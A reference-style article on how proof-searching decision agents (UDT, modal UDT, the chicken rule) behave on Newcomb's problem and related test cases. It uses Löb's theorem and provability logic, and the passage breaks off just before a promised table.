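# How proof-based decision agents behave on Newcomb's problem and similar test cases

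## Background: predictors, programs and provability

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory about an agent who must choose after someone has predicted the choice. The predictor, whose record is excellent, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, or nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The contents are fixed before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969.

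Decision theorists have disagreed about it ever since. Under causal decision theory, the agent picks the action with the best effects, and the choice has no effect on box B. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) gives the payoffs in *Timeless Decision Theory*. If box B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking box B alone pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, the payoffs are $1,000 and $0. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case, so the causal theorist takes both. Under evidential decision theory, the agent picks the action that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time. A one-boxer then gets $990,000 on average and a two-boxer gets $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box.

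Both arguments rely on sentences that begin "if I took one box". For an agent whose reasoning is deterministic, at least one such sentence describes something that will never happen, and it isn't obvious what makes it true or false. One way to make this precise is to use a proof-based decision agent, a computer program that searches for formal proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, the result is $1,000,000" and acts on the proofs it finds. When the agent's surroundings are also a program, the question of what it does on Newcomb's problem has a mathematical answer. Finding that answer requires some logic, because the agent proves things about itself.

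### A decision problem as a program

Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. With U for the world program, which encodes the whole problem and returns the payoff, and A for the agent program, which returns an action, his version amounts to this:

```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    if A() == 2:
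        return box_a + box_b
    return box_b
```

Here 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The first call to A, in the line that fills box B, is the prediction, which the predictor makes by running the agent's own code. The second call is the agent's actual choice. Since A is deterministic, both calls return the same number, so U can only return 1,000,000 or 1,000. Slepnev's formulation therefore rules out the causal theorist's other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and $0. Modeling the predictor as a psychologist with a 99% record, or as a mathematician who proves theorems about A, would require a different U.

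U has no free variables and takes no input, so its output is as fixed as the value of 2 + 2. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Vladimir Nesov, 2010) addresses how A can still influence that output. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome is an explicit function of some setting, and the solver looks for the best setting. Here, the value of U follows logically from the value of A, and the agent has to discover this by reasoning. The same implications hold even if A's name does not appear in U's code, as long as U calls a program that provably returns the same answer as A.

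To reason like this, A needs the source code of U, which contains A, so A needs its own source code. A text can't simply include a complete quotation of itself, since the quotation would be as long as the whole text. Programmers get around this by quining. They write a template with one blank and fill the blank with a quotation of the template. The template's instructions take the string in the blank, insert a quotation of that string into the string's own blank, and store the result. When the program runs, the stored result is the program's complete source code, which the remaining instructions can use as data. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this works for any computation on the code.

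A has the source code of both programs, but it can't find out what U returns by running it. U calls A, which would run U again, and no call would ever return. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out the same regress for two players who each try to simulate the other. A therefore has to prove things about U from its source code. Some proofs are easy. From the code above, it is clear that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000, even without knowing what A will return. U can still run A, because A never runs U.

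A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it examines, and tracking this limit makes every argument messier. Theorists therefore often give the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that instantly answers whether a given statement has a proof. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses such an oracle to prove that its agent one-boxes. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the approach these agents were developed from.

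### What Peano arithmetic proves about itself

The agent's proofs must be in a specific formal system, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA can be used to reason about boxes and predictors because numbers can encode any finite text, including programs, records of their runs, and proofs. "A() = 1" becomes the statement that some number encodes a run of A ending in the output 1. Programs with an oracle need a more elaborate encoding. Similarly, "PA proves φ" becomes the statement that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. This statement is written □φ and read "φ is provable in PA".

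A system is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent system can be unsound, which matters for agents that act on proofs. If we write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the consistency of PA is the statement ¬□⊥. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom therefore gives a system that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. Almost all mathematicians take PA to be sound, and the results about these agents depend on that assumption.

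PA can do a fair amount of reasoning about its own proofs. Martin Löb isolated three facts that suffice for most purposes:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry it out.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ): from proofs of an implication and of its premise one can assemble a proof of the conclusion.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

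If PA is sound, every sentence of the form □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") is true, but PA does not prove them all. By Löb's theorem, **if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also needs the diagonal lemma, the arithmetic version of quining. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B holds if and only if B has the property". Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ.

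1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. So PA proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). This implication is itself provable, and distributing the box over it gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. PA also proves □ψ → □□ψ. The condition □□ψ therefore comes for free, which leaves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption PA proves □φ → φ. Chaining this to □ψ → □φ gives □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is exactly what ψ is equivalent to. So PA proves ψ.
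6. Since PA proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and □ψ → φ then delivers φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

Löb found the theorem while answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence φ equivalent to its own provability is provable. By Löb's theorem it is, because PA proves □φ → φ by construction and hence proves φ. Without the theorem, either answer looks coherent, since φ would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none.

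The program version of Henkin's sentence shows why decision theorists care about Löb's theorem. In this version, a program A returns 1 if PA proves that A returns 1, and returns 2 otherwise. PA therefore proves □(A() = 1) → A() = 1 from the source code, and by Löb's theorem it proves A() = 1. The program finds the proof and returns 1, which resolves the circularity. More generally, Patrick LaVictoire writes that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". The passage appears in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

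### From programs to formulas

An agent's behavior depends on which statements it tries to prove and how it responds to each result. Provability logic represents these features and leaves out the other details of the agent's source code. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q for statements, the usual connectives, and □ for provability. The standard system is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. It has the laws of propositional logic, the rule for distributing □ over an implication, and the rule that if φ is a theorem then so is □φ. Its remaining axiom is □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem in symbols.

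Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL, though a small system, captures everything PA can prove about provability that GL's language can express. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical statements. As Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* stresses, this means nobody needs to memorise the axioms of GL. To show that GL proves something, it is enough to argue that PA would. A mechanical procedure can also decide whether GL proves a given formula, while no such procedure exists for PA as a whole.

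If p stands for "A() = 1", the world program for Newcomb's problem translates to "U() = 1,000,000 if and only if p". Here p has no box because U runs A and uses its output. In the agent's formula, every mention of A or U is inside a box because the agent can only check what is provable about them. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that these boxes express the agent's inability to run its own universe.

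The boxes also guarantee one definite answer to what the agent does, which self-reference usually puts at risk. A program that tries to run itself and return the same result corresponds to p ↔ p, which is true whether p is true or false. If it tries to return the opposite result, it corresponds to p ↔ ¬p, which no truth value satisfies. (Both programs run forever.) Neither problem can occur when every p is inside a box. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that for any such formula φ(p), there is a formula H, without p in it, such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). This is the fixed point theorem, and H is called a fixed point of φ. All fixed points of the same φ are provably equivalent.

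That theorem must be extended before it applies to an actual program, because "A() = 1" is a long sentence about numbers and H is a short formula made of boxes and ⊥. Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness extends to arithmetic. If PA proves that two arithmetical sentences each satisfy the equation, PA proves the two equivalent. So if the source code lets PA prove (A() = 1) ↔ φ(A() = 1), then PA proves (A() = 1) ↔ H. Two agents written in different programming languages, with different ways of encoding proofs as numbers, must act alike if they satisfy the same equation. An agent with more than two actions needs one letter and one equation per action, and the theorem also covers such systems of equations.

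### Stronger systems

PA cannot prove its own consistency, so one natural way to strengthen it is to add the statement that it is consistent as an axiom, which gives PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so the step can be repeated. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In symbols, PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly if PA proves □⊥, so PA+2 adds the axiom ¬□□⊥ to PA+1, and the axiom for each further level has one more box. If PA is sound, every PA+n is sound.

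The extra strength of PA+1 matters for proving that something has no proof in PA. Take a player that always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. PA proves that the player defects, but it does not prove that *there is no PA proof that it cooperates*, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the player cooperates. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can prove that no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues call the distinction essential, and one of their agents works only because it runs one of its two checks in PA+1.

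### The chain of worlds

Working out fixed points by hand is straightforward, though it can be slow. Logicians evaluate formulas of GL in "possible worlds", and for formulas without letters these worlds can form a single line of stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, ⊥ is false and the ordinary connectives behave as usual. The formula □φ is true at a stage exactly when φ is true at every earlier stage.

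Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥. It is a picture of how things would look if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. At stage 1 there is an earlier stage at which ⊥ is false, so □⊥ is false, but □□⊥ is still true. At stage 2 that fails too. Each stage in effect rules out one more way for the tower of systems to collapse, and this is why a finished table can be read as follows:

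- PA proves a formula if the formula is true at every stage.
- PA+n proves it if it is true at stage n and every later stage.
- It is actually true if it is true at all sufficiently late stages.

The rule for PA combines Solovay's theorem with Krister Segerberg's 1971 result that GL proves exactly the formulas true throughout all finite structures of a certain branching kind. Whether a formula without letters is true at a world depends only on the world's height above the bottom, so the branching doesn't matter. The rule for PA+n follows because the axioms it adds to PA, ¬□⊥ up to ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes, are all true exactly from stage n on. The rule for actual truth uses an old theorem that every letterless formula is equivalent to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, which George Boolos presents in *On GL*, a chapter of his 1993 book *The Logic of Provability*. If PA is sound, all of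 these are false in reality, and the ones that occur in a given formula are also false at every late enough stage, so the late stages agree with reality about the formula.

A small example comes from cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*; cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name. Dressed up as a story, it goes like this. An agent faces a button. The world program returns 10 if the agent leaves the button alone and 5 if the agent presses it. The agent follows a crude rule: press if PA proves "if I press, the world returns 10", and otherwise don't press. Let p be "the agent presses". The world returns 10 exactly if p is false, so the agent's rule reads

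p ↔ □(p → ¬p).

The implication p → ¬p is true exactly when p is false, so this simplifies to p ↔ □¬p. The agent presses if and only if PA proves that it doesn't press. The table shows what the agent does, which is hard to tell from the formula alone. In each row, the rows above determine □¬p, which determines p, which determines ¬p.

| Stage | □¬p | p | ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
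| 1 | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |

At stage 0, □¬p is true because there are no earlier stages, so p is true. At stage 1, □¬p is false because ¬p is false at stage 0, so p is false. The same holds at stage 2, because □¬p requires ¬p to be true at every earlier stage, including stage 0.

The table can safely stop here. Once a boxed statement becomes false, it stays false at all later stages, because the row that refuted it remains in the table. If all boxed statements have the same truth values in two successive rows, every later row repeats those rows. A table with k different boxed statements therefore settles by stage k.

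At late stages p is false, so in reality the agent sensibly leaves the button alone and the world returns 10. PA, the system in which the agent reasons, does not prove this, because ¬p fails at stage 0. PA+1 does prove it. Since p and □⊥ are both true only at stage 0, the fixed point is □⊥, which means the agent presses the button if and only if PA is inconsistent.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, from an online mathematics reference, applies the same table-filling to two classical sentences. Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p, is false at stage 0 and true from stage 1 on, so it is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Henkin's sentence, p ↔ □p, is true at stage 0 and therefore at every later stage, as Löb's theorem implies.

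Some agents and predictors search for proofs in PA+k instead of PA, which requires only a small change to the box. "PA+k proves φ" is true at a stage if φ is true at every earlier stage numbered k or higher. In the button example, "PA+1 proves ¬p" is true at stages 0 and 1 because there are no earlier stages to check, and at every later stage because ¬p holds from stage 1 on. Since it is true at every stage, PA proves that PA+1 proves that the agent won't press, although PA can't prove that the agent won't press.

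## How a proof-searching agent chooses

In formal logic, a statement of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where a is an action and u is a payoff, is true whenever A() = a is false. A returns only one action, so every such statement about any other action is true, however absurd the payoff.

An agent can therefore have only true beliefs about its options and still choose badly. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described a world that returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 if A() = 2. Suppose the agent believes that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. It takes action 2 and gets 5. Both beliefs are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1.

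Requiring proof instead of truth doesn't fully solve this. If A is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove what A returns by tracing its run, and can then prove any claim about what follows if A returns a different action. The agent's choice depends on which of these proofs it finds and how it uses them.

### Taking the best proven payoff

Slepnev's 2010 agent examines every proof up to a fixed length L and takes the action with the highest payoff it has found:

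```
def A():
    best_action, best_payoff = 1, -infinity
    for each proof of length at most L:
        if it proves "A() = a implies U() = u" and u > best_payoff:
            best_action, best_payoff = a, u
    return best_action
```

This version returns action 1 if the search finds nothing. Slepnev left that case open, but when a reader asked about it, suggested returning a random action or zero.

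If PA is sound, the agent gets the best payoff U offers whenever L is large enough for the search to find the payoff that U's code assigns to each action. Let u* be the highest payoff found, which must be at least as high as the best payoff U offers. The agent takes the action paired with u*, which makes the first half of the proved implication true, so U returns u*. Since U never returns more than its best payoff, u* is that payoff. The search may also find proofs that assign absurd payoffs to the other actions, but none of these payoffs can exceed u*, so they don't reduce what the agent gets.

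The agent can't use this argument to prove that it won't take the inferior action, as one reader worked out after first wondering why it couldn't. It can rule out further proofs, and so predict its own choice, only by assuming that its proof system is consistent, which it can't prove. If it did prove that it won't take the inferior action, it could derive that the action pays a billion dollars. It would then take the action, contradicting the proof.

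In simple worlds, an easier method is to replace each call to A in U's code with a fixed action, run the result for each possible action, and pick the one that scores best. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little in such cases. It helps when U also calls an equivalent program under another name, because substitution would miss that call.

The weak point is the search limit, L. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it "a magic constant" because nothing in U's code determines how large it should be. If L is too small, the search may miss the correct payoff for the best action and find only an absurd one. Without a limit, the search never finishes, so the agent has to stop at some proof, and a proof of an absurd payoff may come first.

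### Five dollars or ten

The standard illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == 5 else 10
```

Here A() = 5 means taking the $5 and A() = 10 means taking the $10. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent with a provability oracle that gets this wrong. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that has a proof. It then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill.

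1. PA proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" from U's code. The agent tests this payoff first, so it records 5 for the $5 bill.
2. Now suppose that PA proves A() = 5. Then PA proves A() ≠ 10, and so it proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", because anything follows from a false premise.
3. The agent tests 0 first for the $10 bill, so it records 0 and never reaches the correct value.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
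5. PA can follow all of this reasoning. It therefore proves "if PA proves A() = 5, then A() = 5", and by Löb's theorem it proves A() = 5.

If PA is sound, the agent takes the $5. The proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is a *spurious proof*, meaning a valid proof that exists only because the agent will not take the $10. Every statement PA has proved here is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has recorded a payoff of 0 for taking it, and that record counts as correct because the agent rejects the $10. The agent would still record 0 if the $10 were replaced with $1 million.

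The argument relies on the agent's search order, and on PA being able to prove what that order is from the agent's code. Benson-Tilsen proves that this type of agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the first payoff it tests for each action, with ties broken in a fixed way. For example, if the agent tests 0 first for both bills, it takes whichever bill its tie-break favors. This is because at stage 0 of the chain of worlds every test succeeds, so the agent records a payoff of 0 for both bills and the tie-break decides. At stage 1 only the bill taken at stage 0 has its correct payoff on record, so the agent takes it again, and the same happens at every later stage.

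Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for these agents. Slepnev then built an example, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), in which the agent checks a proof that another program supplies:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    # "choice" means the value of A(Q())
    if P validly proves that some choice a gives payoff u
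       and that every other choice gives at most u:
        return a
    otherwise, decide in some other way
```

The agent accepts an action only if the program Q supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as any alternative, but a malicious Q can still make it take action 1. Let X be the statement that U returns 5 if the agent chooses 1, and at most 5 if it chooses anything else. Q searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. If X is provable, the agent therefore accepts the proof and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent receives a valid proof of X and takes 5 instead of 10.

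An agent could end up with such a proof even if no one intended to mislead it. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns the 10. Any non-spurious proof that the other action is better must work through that computation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. A search that favors actions with short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If U returned 0 instead of 10 after the long computation, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to the right action.

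### The chicken rule

The agent that Slepnev and Nesov described in 2011 has a provability oracle for a formal system S, such as PA, so it needs no length limit. It guards against spurious proofs with an extra step at the beginning:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
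        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

The first loop is the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had formulated it earlier that year as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If S proved A() ≠ a for some action a, the agent would take the first such action it came to, and S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore proves no such statement, and the agent always gets past the first loop. Even so, the rule's presence in the source code limits what S can prove about the agent. If S proved both the correct payoff for action a and a spurious one, the two would contradict each other, and S could combine the proofs into a proof that A() ≠ a, which a sound S cannot prove. Each action therefore has at most one provable payoff, and the order in which the agent searches doesn't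 matter.

In the choice between the bills, the rule breaks step 5 of the Löb argument. If PA proved A() = 5, it would also prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent would take the $10. More generally, a sound S can never prove which action the agent takes, because it would then rule out the others, and the agent would take one of them. People can still prove which action it takes by reasoning in a stronger system that can prove S is sound. One commenter suggested that the usual set theory, ZFC, would probably be strong enough when S is PA.

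S must be sound here, not just consistent. The post first stated that a violation would make S inconsistent, and Slepnev corrected this to "unsound" after a reader objected. Commenters later showed that if there are two actions and S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, as PA does with □⊥ added as an axiom, the agent takes the second action on its list whatever the payoffs are. Such an S proves that every statement has a proof, including the first statement the agent tests, so it proves that the agent takes the first action. It therefore proves that the agent does not take the second. Since S is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent does not take the first, so the agent takes the second.

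Readers suggested other remedies. One was to ignore an implication if its shortest proof goes through "the agent won't do this". Slepnev replied that someone could bring back the Löbian traps by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another was to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. That would work only if copies of the agent made the same random choices, which Slepnev considered unrealistic in a prisoner's dilemma.

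The chicken rule has drawbacks too. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action with probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

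A separate problem is that, in the second loop, the agent gives up as soon as one action has no provable payoff, even if it has proved that another has a high payoff. A commenter proposed counting such unprovable actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal. The 2011 agent is optimal in the narrower sense that it takes the action S proves to be best, when there is one.

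### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT avoids both the explicit chicken rule and the need to give up. Its name comes from modal logic, the branch of logic that studies operators such as □. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, published this version of the algorithm:

```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
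        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u": return a
    return the default action
```

cousin_it describes the agent slightly differently. It collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then takes the action from the pair with the best outcome. The choice is the same, apart from the handling of ties. One proof is enough for the agent to act, so an action with no provable payoff doesn't stop it.

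In the comments, Slepnev remarked that the chicken rule was gone and that he couldn't remember why it had been needed. Abram Demski pointed out that the new agent implicitly contains a version of the rule. Suppose PA proves A() ≠ a. Then PA proves that a leads to any outcome, including the best one on the list. The agent therefore stops during its first pass, with either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent can't take a, so it takes the other action and really gets the best outcome. Fallenstein summed this up by saying that the agent either gets the best outcome on the list or finds no spurious proofs.

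If the list begins with an outcome that no action can produce, only the second possibility remains. A proof that some action leads to that outcome amounts to a proof that the agent won't take the action. In its first pass, the agent looks for such a proof for each action and takes the action if it finds one, which is exactly the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that the same change fixes the agent that recorded the first payoff it found for each action. If that agent starts every search with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, it always gets the best result available, and no other search order guarantees this.

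This protection works only when the agent is reasoning about itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, someone uses the same search to advise a program that always returns "Low". The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the search tries Med before High. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3, and the search recommends Med. If modal UDT were evaluating its own actions, returning Med would refute the proof, but this program returns Low regardless of the advice, so the proof is never refuted.

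### Modal UDT as a formula

Fallenstein wrote modal UDT as a formula of provability logic, in a version that can use stronger axioms than PA. Let PA+φ be PA with one extra axiom φ. PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so the ordinary box can also express provability in PA+φ.

Number the outcomes from 1 (best) to n (worst), and the actions from 1 to m, with action 1 as the default. Let Aᵢ be the statement that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ the statement that outcome j results. The agent's test of outcome j and action i succeeds when the following is true:

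T(j, i) = □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ))

Let F(j, i) be the statement that T(j, i) is the *first* test to succeed. In other words, T(j, i) is true, and T(j′, i′) is false for every pair in which j′ is less than j, or in which j′ = j and i′ is less than i. For every action except the default, the formula is

Aᵢ ↔ F(1, i) ∨ F(2, i) ∨ … ∨ F(n, i)

The default action has one more way to be chosen:

A₁ ↔ F(1, 1) ∨ F(2, 1) ∨ … ∨ F(n, 1) ∨ (every test fails)

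Either one test is the first to succeed or every test fails, so the agent takes exactly one action. Every action or outcome on the right-hand side appears inside a box, so the fixed point theorem gives a unique answer once the world's formulas replace the Uⱼ.

These formulas become very short in the example with the two bills. Suppose φ adds nothing to PA, the outcomes are $10 and $5, and the agent tries the $5 bill first. Let p be "the agent takes the $5". The agent first looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, which amounts to a proof of ¬p. If it finds none, it looks for a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, which it always finds. So p ↔ □¬p, the same formula as in the button example, and the agent takes the $10.

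### Details that can change the result

The order of the actions, the list of outcomes, the proof system and the default action can all affect what modal UDT does or what others can prove about it. The table shows four versions of the agent that choose between the bills using PA. Two of them have an extra outcome of $1,000, which neither action can produce. The middle columns give the bill that the agent takes at each stage of the chain of worlds.

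| Tries first | Outcomes on the list | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 onward | Weakest system that proves the agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10, $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 | PA |
| $5 | $10, $5 | $5 | $10 | $10 | PA+1 |
| $10 | $1,000, $10, $5 | $10 | $5 | $10 | PA+2 |
| $5 | $1,000, $10, $5 | $5 | $10 | $10 | PA+1 |

All four agents take the $10, but a predictor that looks for proofs in PA can predict this only for the agent in the first row. A spurious proof that taking the $5 would yield $10 is also available to that agent, but it does no harm because the agent already gets the best outcome on its list.

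In other problems, the order in which the agent tries the actions affects the payoff itself. Suppose the agent must bet either that PA is consistent or that it is inconsistent, and the only outcomes are winning and losing. If PA were inconsistent, every test would succeed, and the agent would take whichever action it tries first. PA can prove this, so it also proves that if the agent takes the action it tries second, PA is consistent.

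If the agent tries "consistent" first, PA proves that betting on "inconsistent" loses. PA can't prove that betting on "consistent" wins, because both bets would then imply that PA is consistent, and PA would have proved its own consistency. The agent finds no proof that either bet wins, so it looks for a proof that a bet loses. It finds the one for "inconsistent", makes that bet, and loses. If the agent tries "inconsistent" first, PA proves that betting on "consistent" wins, and the agent makes that bet and wins. An agent that uses PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom, wins in either order.

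The agent never uses its default action in this example, because one of its tests always succeeds. The default would matter if the agent didn't test for the worst outcome. An agent that tries "consistent" first and tests only for winning finds no proof, so it wins if its default is "consistent" and loses otherwise.

Stronger axioms can remove much of this dependence on the details. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival agent that a provability-logic formula can describe. The problem must be provably fair, meaning that the logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. Modal UDT then does at least as well as the rival if its own axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what outcome follows. This is because the search reaches the rival's action and outcome unless it stops earlier, which it does only at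 an outcome at least as good. PA+n is enough for a large enough n, so the axioms don't have to be tailored to the rival, although the n required depends on the problem and the rival. The result also holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

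## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

A predictor who runs the agent's own code is never wrong, and she is easy to write into a program. Slepnev and Nesov tried out their oracle agent on such a predictor in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Their world program rearranges the lines of Slepnev's 2010 version but returns the same payoffs:

```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0              # the prediction
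    return box_b if A() == 1 else box_a + box_b     # the choice
```

As before, 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The agent observes nothing informative before it chooses, since box B is opaque and box A always holds $1,000. An updateless agent chooses without first discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out, so being updateless makes no difference here. The agent's choice depends only on the proof search and on how U is written.

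### Why the oracle agent one-boxes

The oracle agent first applies the chicken rule, taking any action that its formal system S proves it won't take. If there is no such action, the agent finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher payoff. Assuming S is sound, the argument that the agent one-boxes has three steps.

1. *S proves the two correct payoffs.* Suppose A() = 1. The second line of U puts $1,000,000 in box B, and the last line returns the contents of box B, so U() = 1,000,000. Now suppose A() = 2. Box B is empty, and the last line returns 1,000 + 0. S can follow both calculations without knowing how A reaches its decision.
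2. *S proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose S proved that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. By step 1, S also proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000, so it would prove A() ≠ 1. A rival payoff for action 2 would likewise give a proof of A() ≠ 2. As the previous section showed, the chicken rule ensures that a sound S proves neither.
3. *The agent compares the two payoffs.* A sound S never triggers the chicken rule, so the agent reaches its search. It finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and returns 1. The predictor's call to A also returns 1, so box B is full and U returns 1,000,000.

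Step 1 does rely on one fact about A, that both calls return the same number. According to a reply under the post, S seems able to prove this given only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

S can carry out step 1 but not step 2. Step 2 says that certain statements have no proof in S. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if S proved step 2, it would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

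People carry out the argument that A() = 1 in a stronger system than the agent's, so it doesn't trigger the agent's chicken rule. One reader thought the argument undermined itself, because an agent that could prove A() = 1 in its own system would two-box under that rule.

A program that simply returns 1 also gets the million, but only because someone chose the 1 with this problem in mind. The oracle agent's code doesn't mention boxes or predictors. If the predictor instead fills box B when she predicts two-boxing, step 1 gives $1,001,000 for two-boxing and $0 for one-boxing, the other steps work as before, and the same agent takes both boxes.

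The agent still one-boxes if it looks for proofs of lower bounds, such as "if A() = 1, then U() is at least 1,000,000". *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* considers this version of the agent, which takes the action with the best bound it has proved. A long enough search finds the bound above, so the best bound is at least 1,000,000. If S is sound, the bound on the action the agent takes is true, so U returns at least 1,000,000, which happens only if the agent one-boxes.

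### Modal UDT with four outcomes

Modal UDT, which searches through outcomes from best to worst, also one-boxes. Its formula is simple enough that one can determine how strong a formal system must be to prove that it does.

Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* describe the problem with four sentences of arithmetic. One is true if the agent one-boxes, one if the predictor predicts one-boxing, one if the agent gets the $1,000, and one if it gets the million. Three equations connect them: the prediction matches the choice, the agent gets the $1,000 exactly if it two-boxes, and it gets the million exactly if the predictor predicted one-boxing.

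The agent's equation makes it look for proofs about four outcomes, from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. These are the four payoffs in the causal theorist's argument, although U can return only the middle two. For each outcome, the agent tries one-boxing before two-boxing. Slepnev remarks that it is easy to prove that this agent one-boxes, but does not say which system the proof uses.

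The chain of worlds answers that question. Let p be "the agent one-boxes". The agent runs its tests in this order:

1. Does PA prove that one-boxing yields $1,001,000? U never returns that amount, so this test succeeds exactly if PA proves that the agent won't one-box, which is □¬p. If it succeeds, the agent one-boxes.
2. Does PA prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000? This test succeeds exactly if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, which is □p. If it succeeds, the agent two-boxes.
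3. Does PA prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000? This is □(p → p), which is always true. The agent one-boxes and never reaches the remaining tests.

The agent therefore one-boxes if the first test succeeds or the second one fails:

p ↔ □¬p ∨ ¬□p

The following table is this reference's own calculation. A test succeeds at a stage if the statement inside its box is true at every earlier stage.

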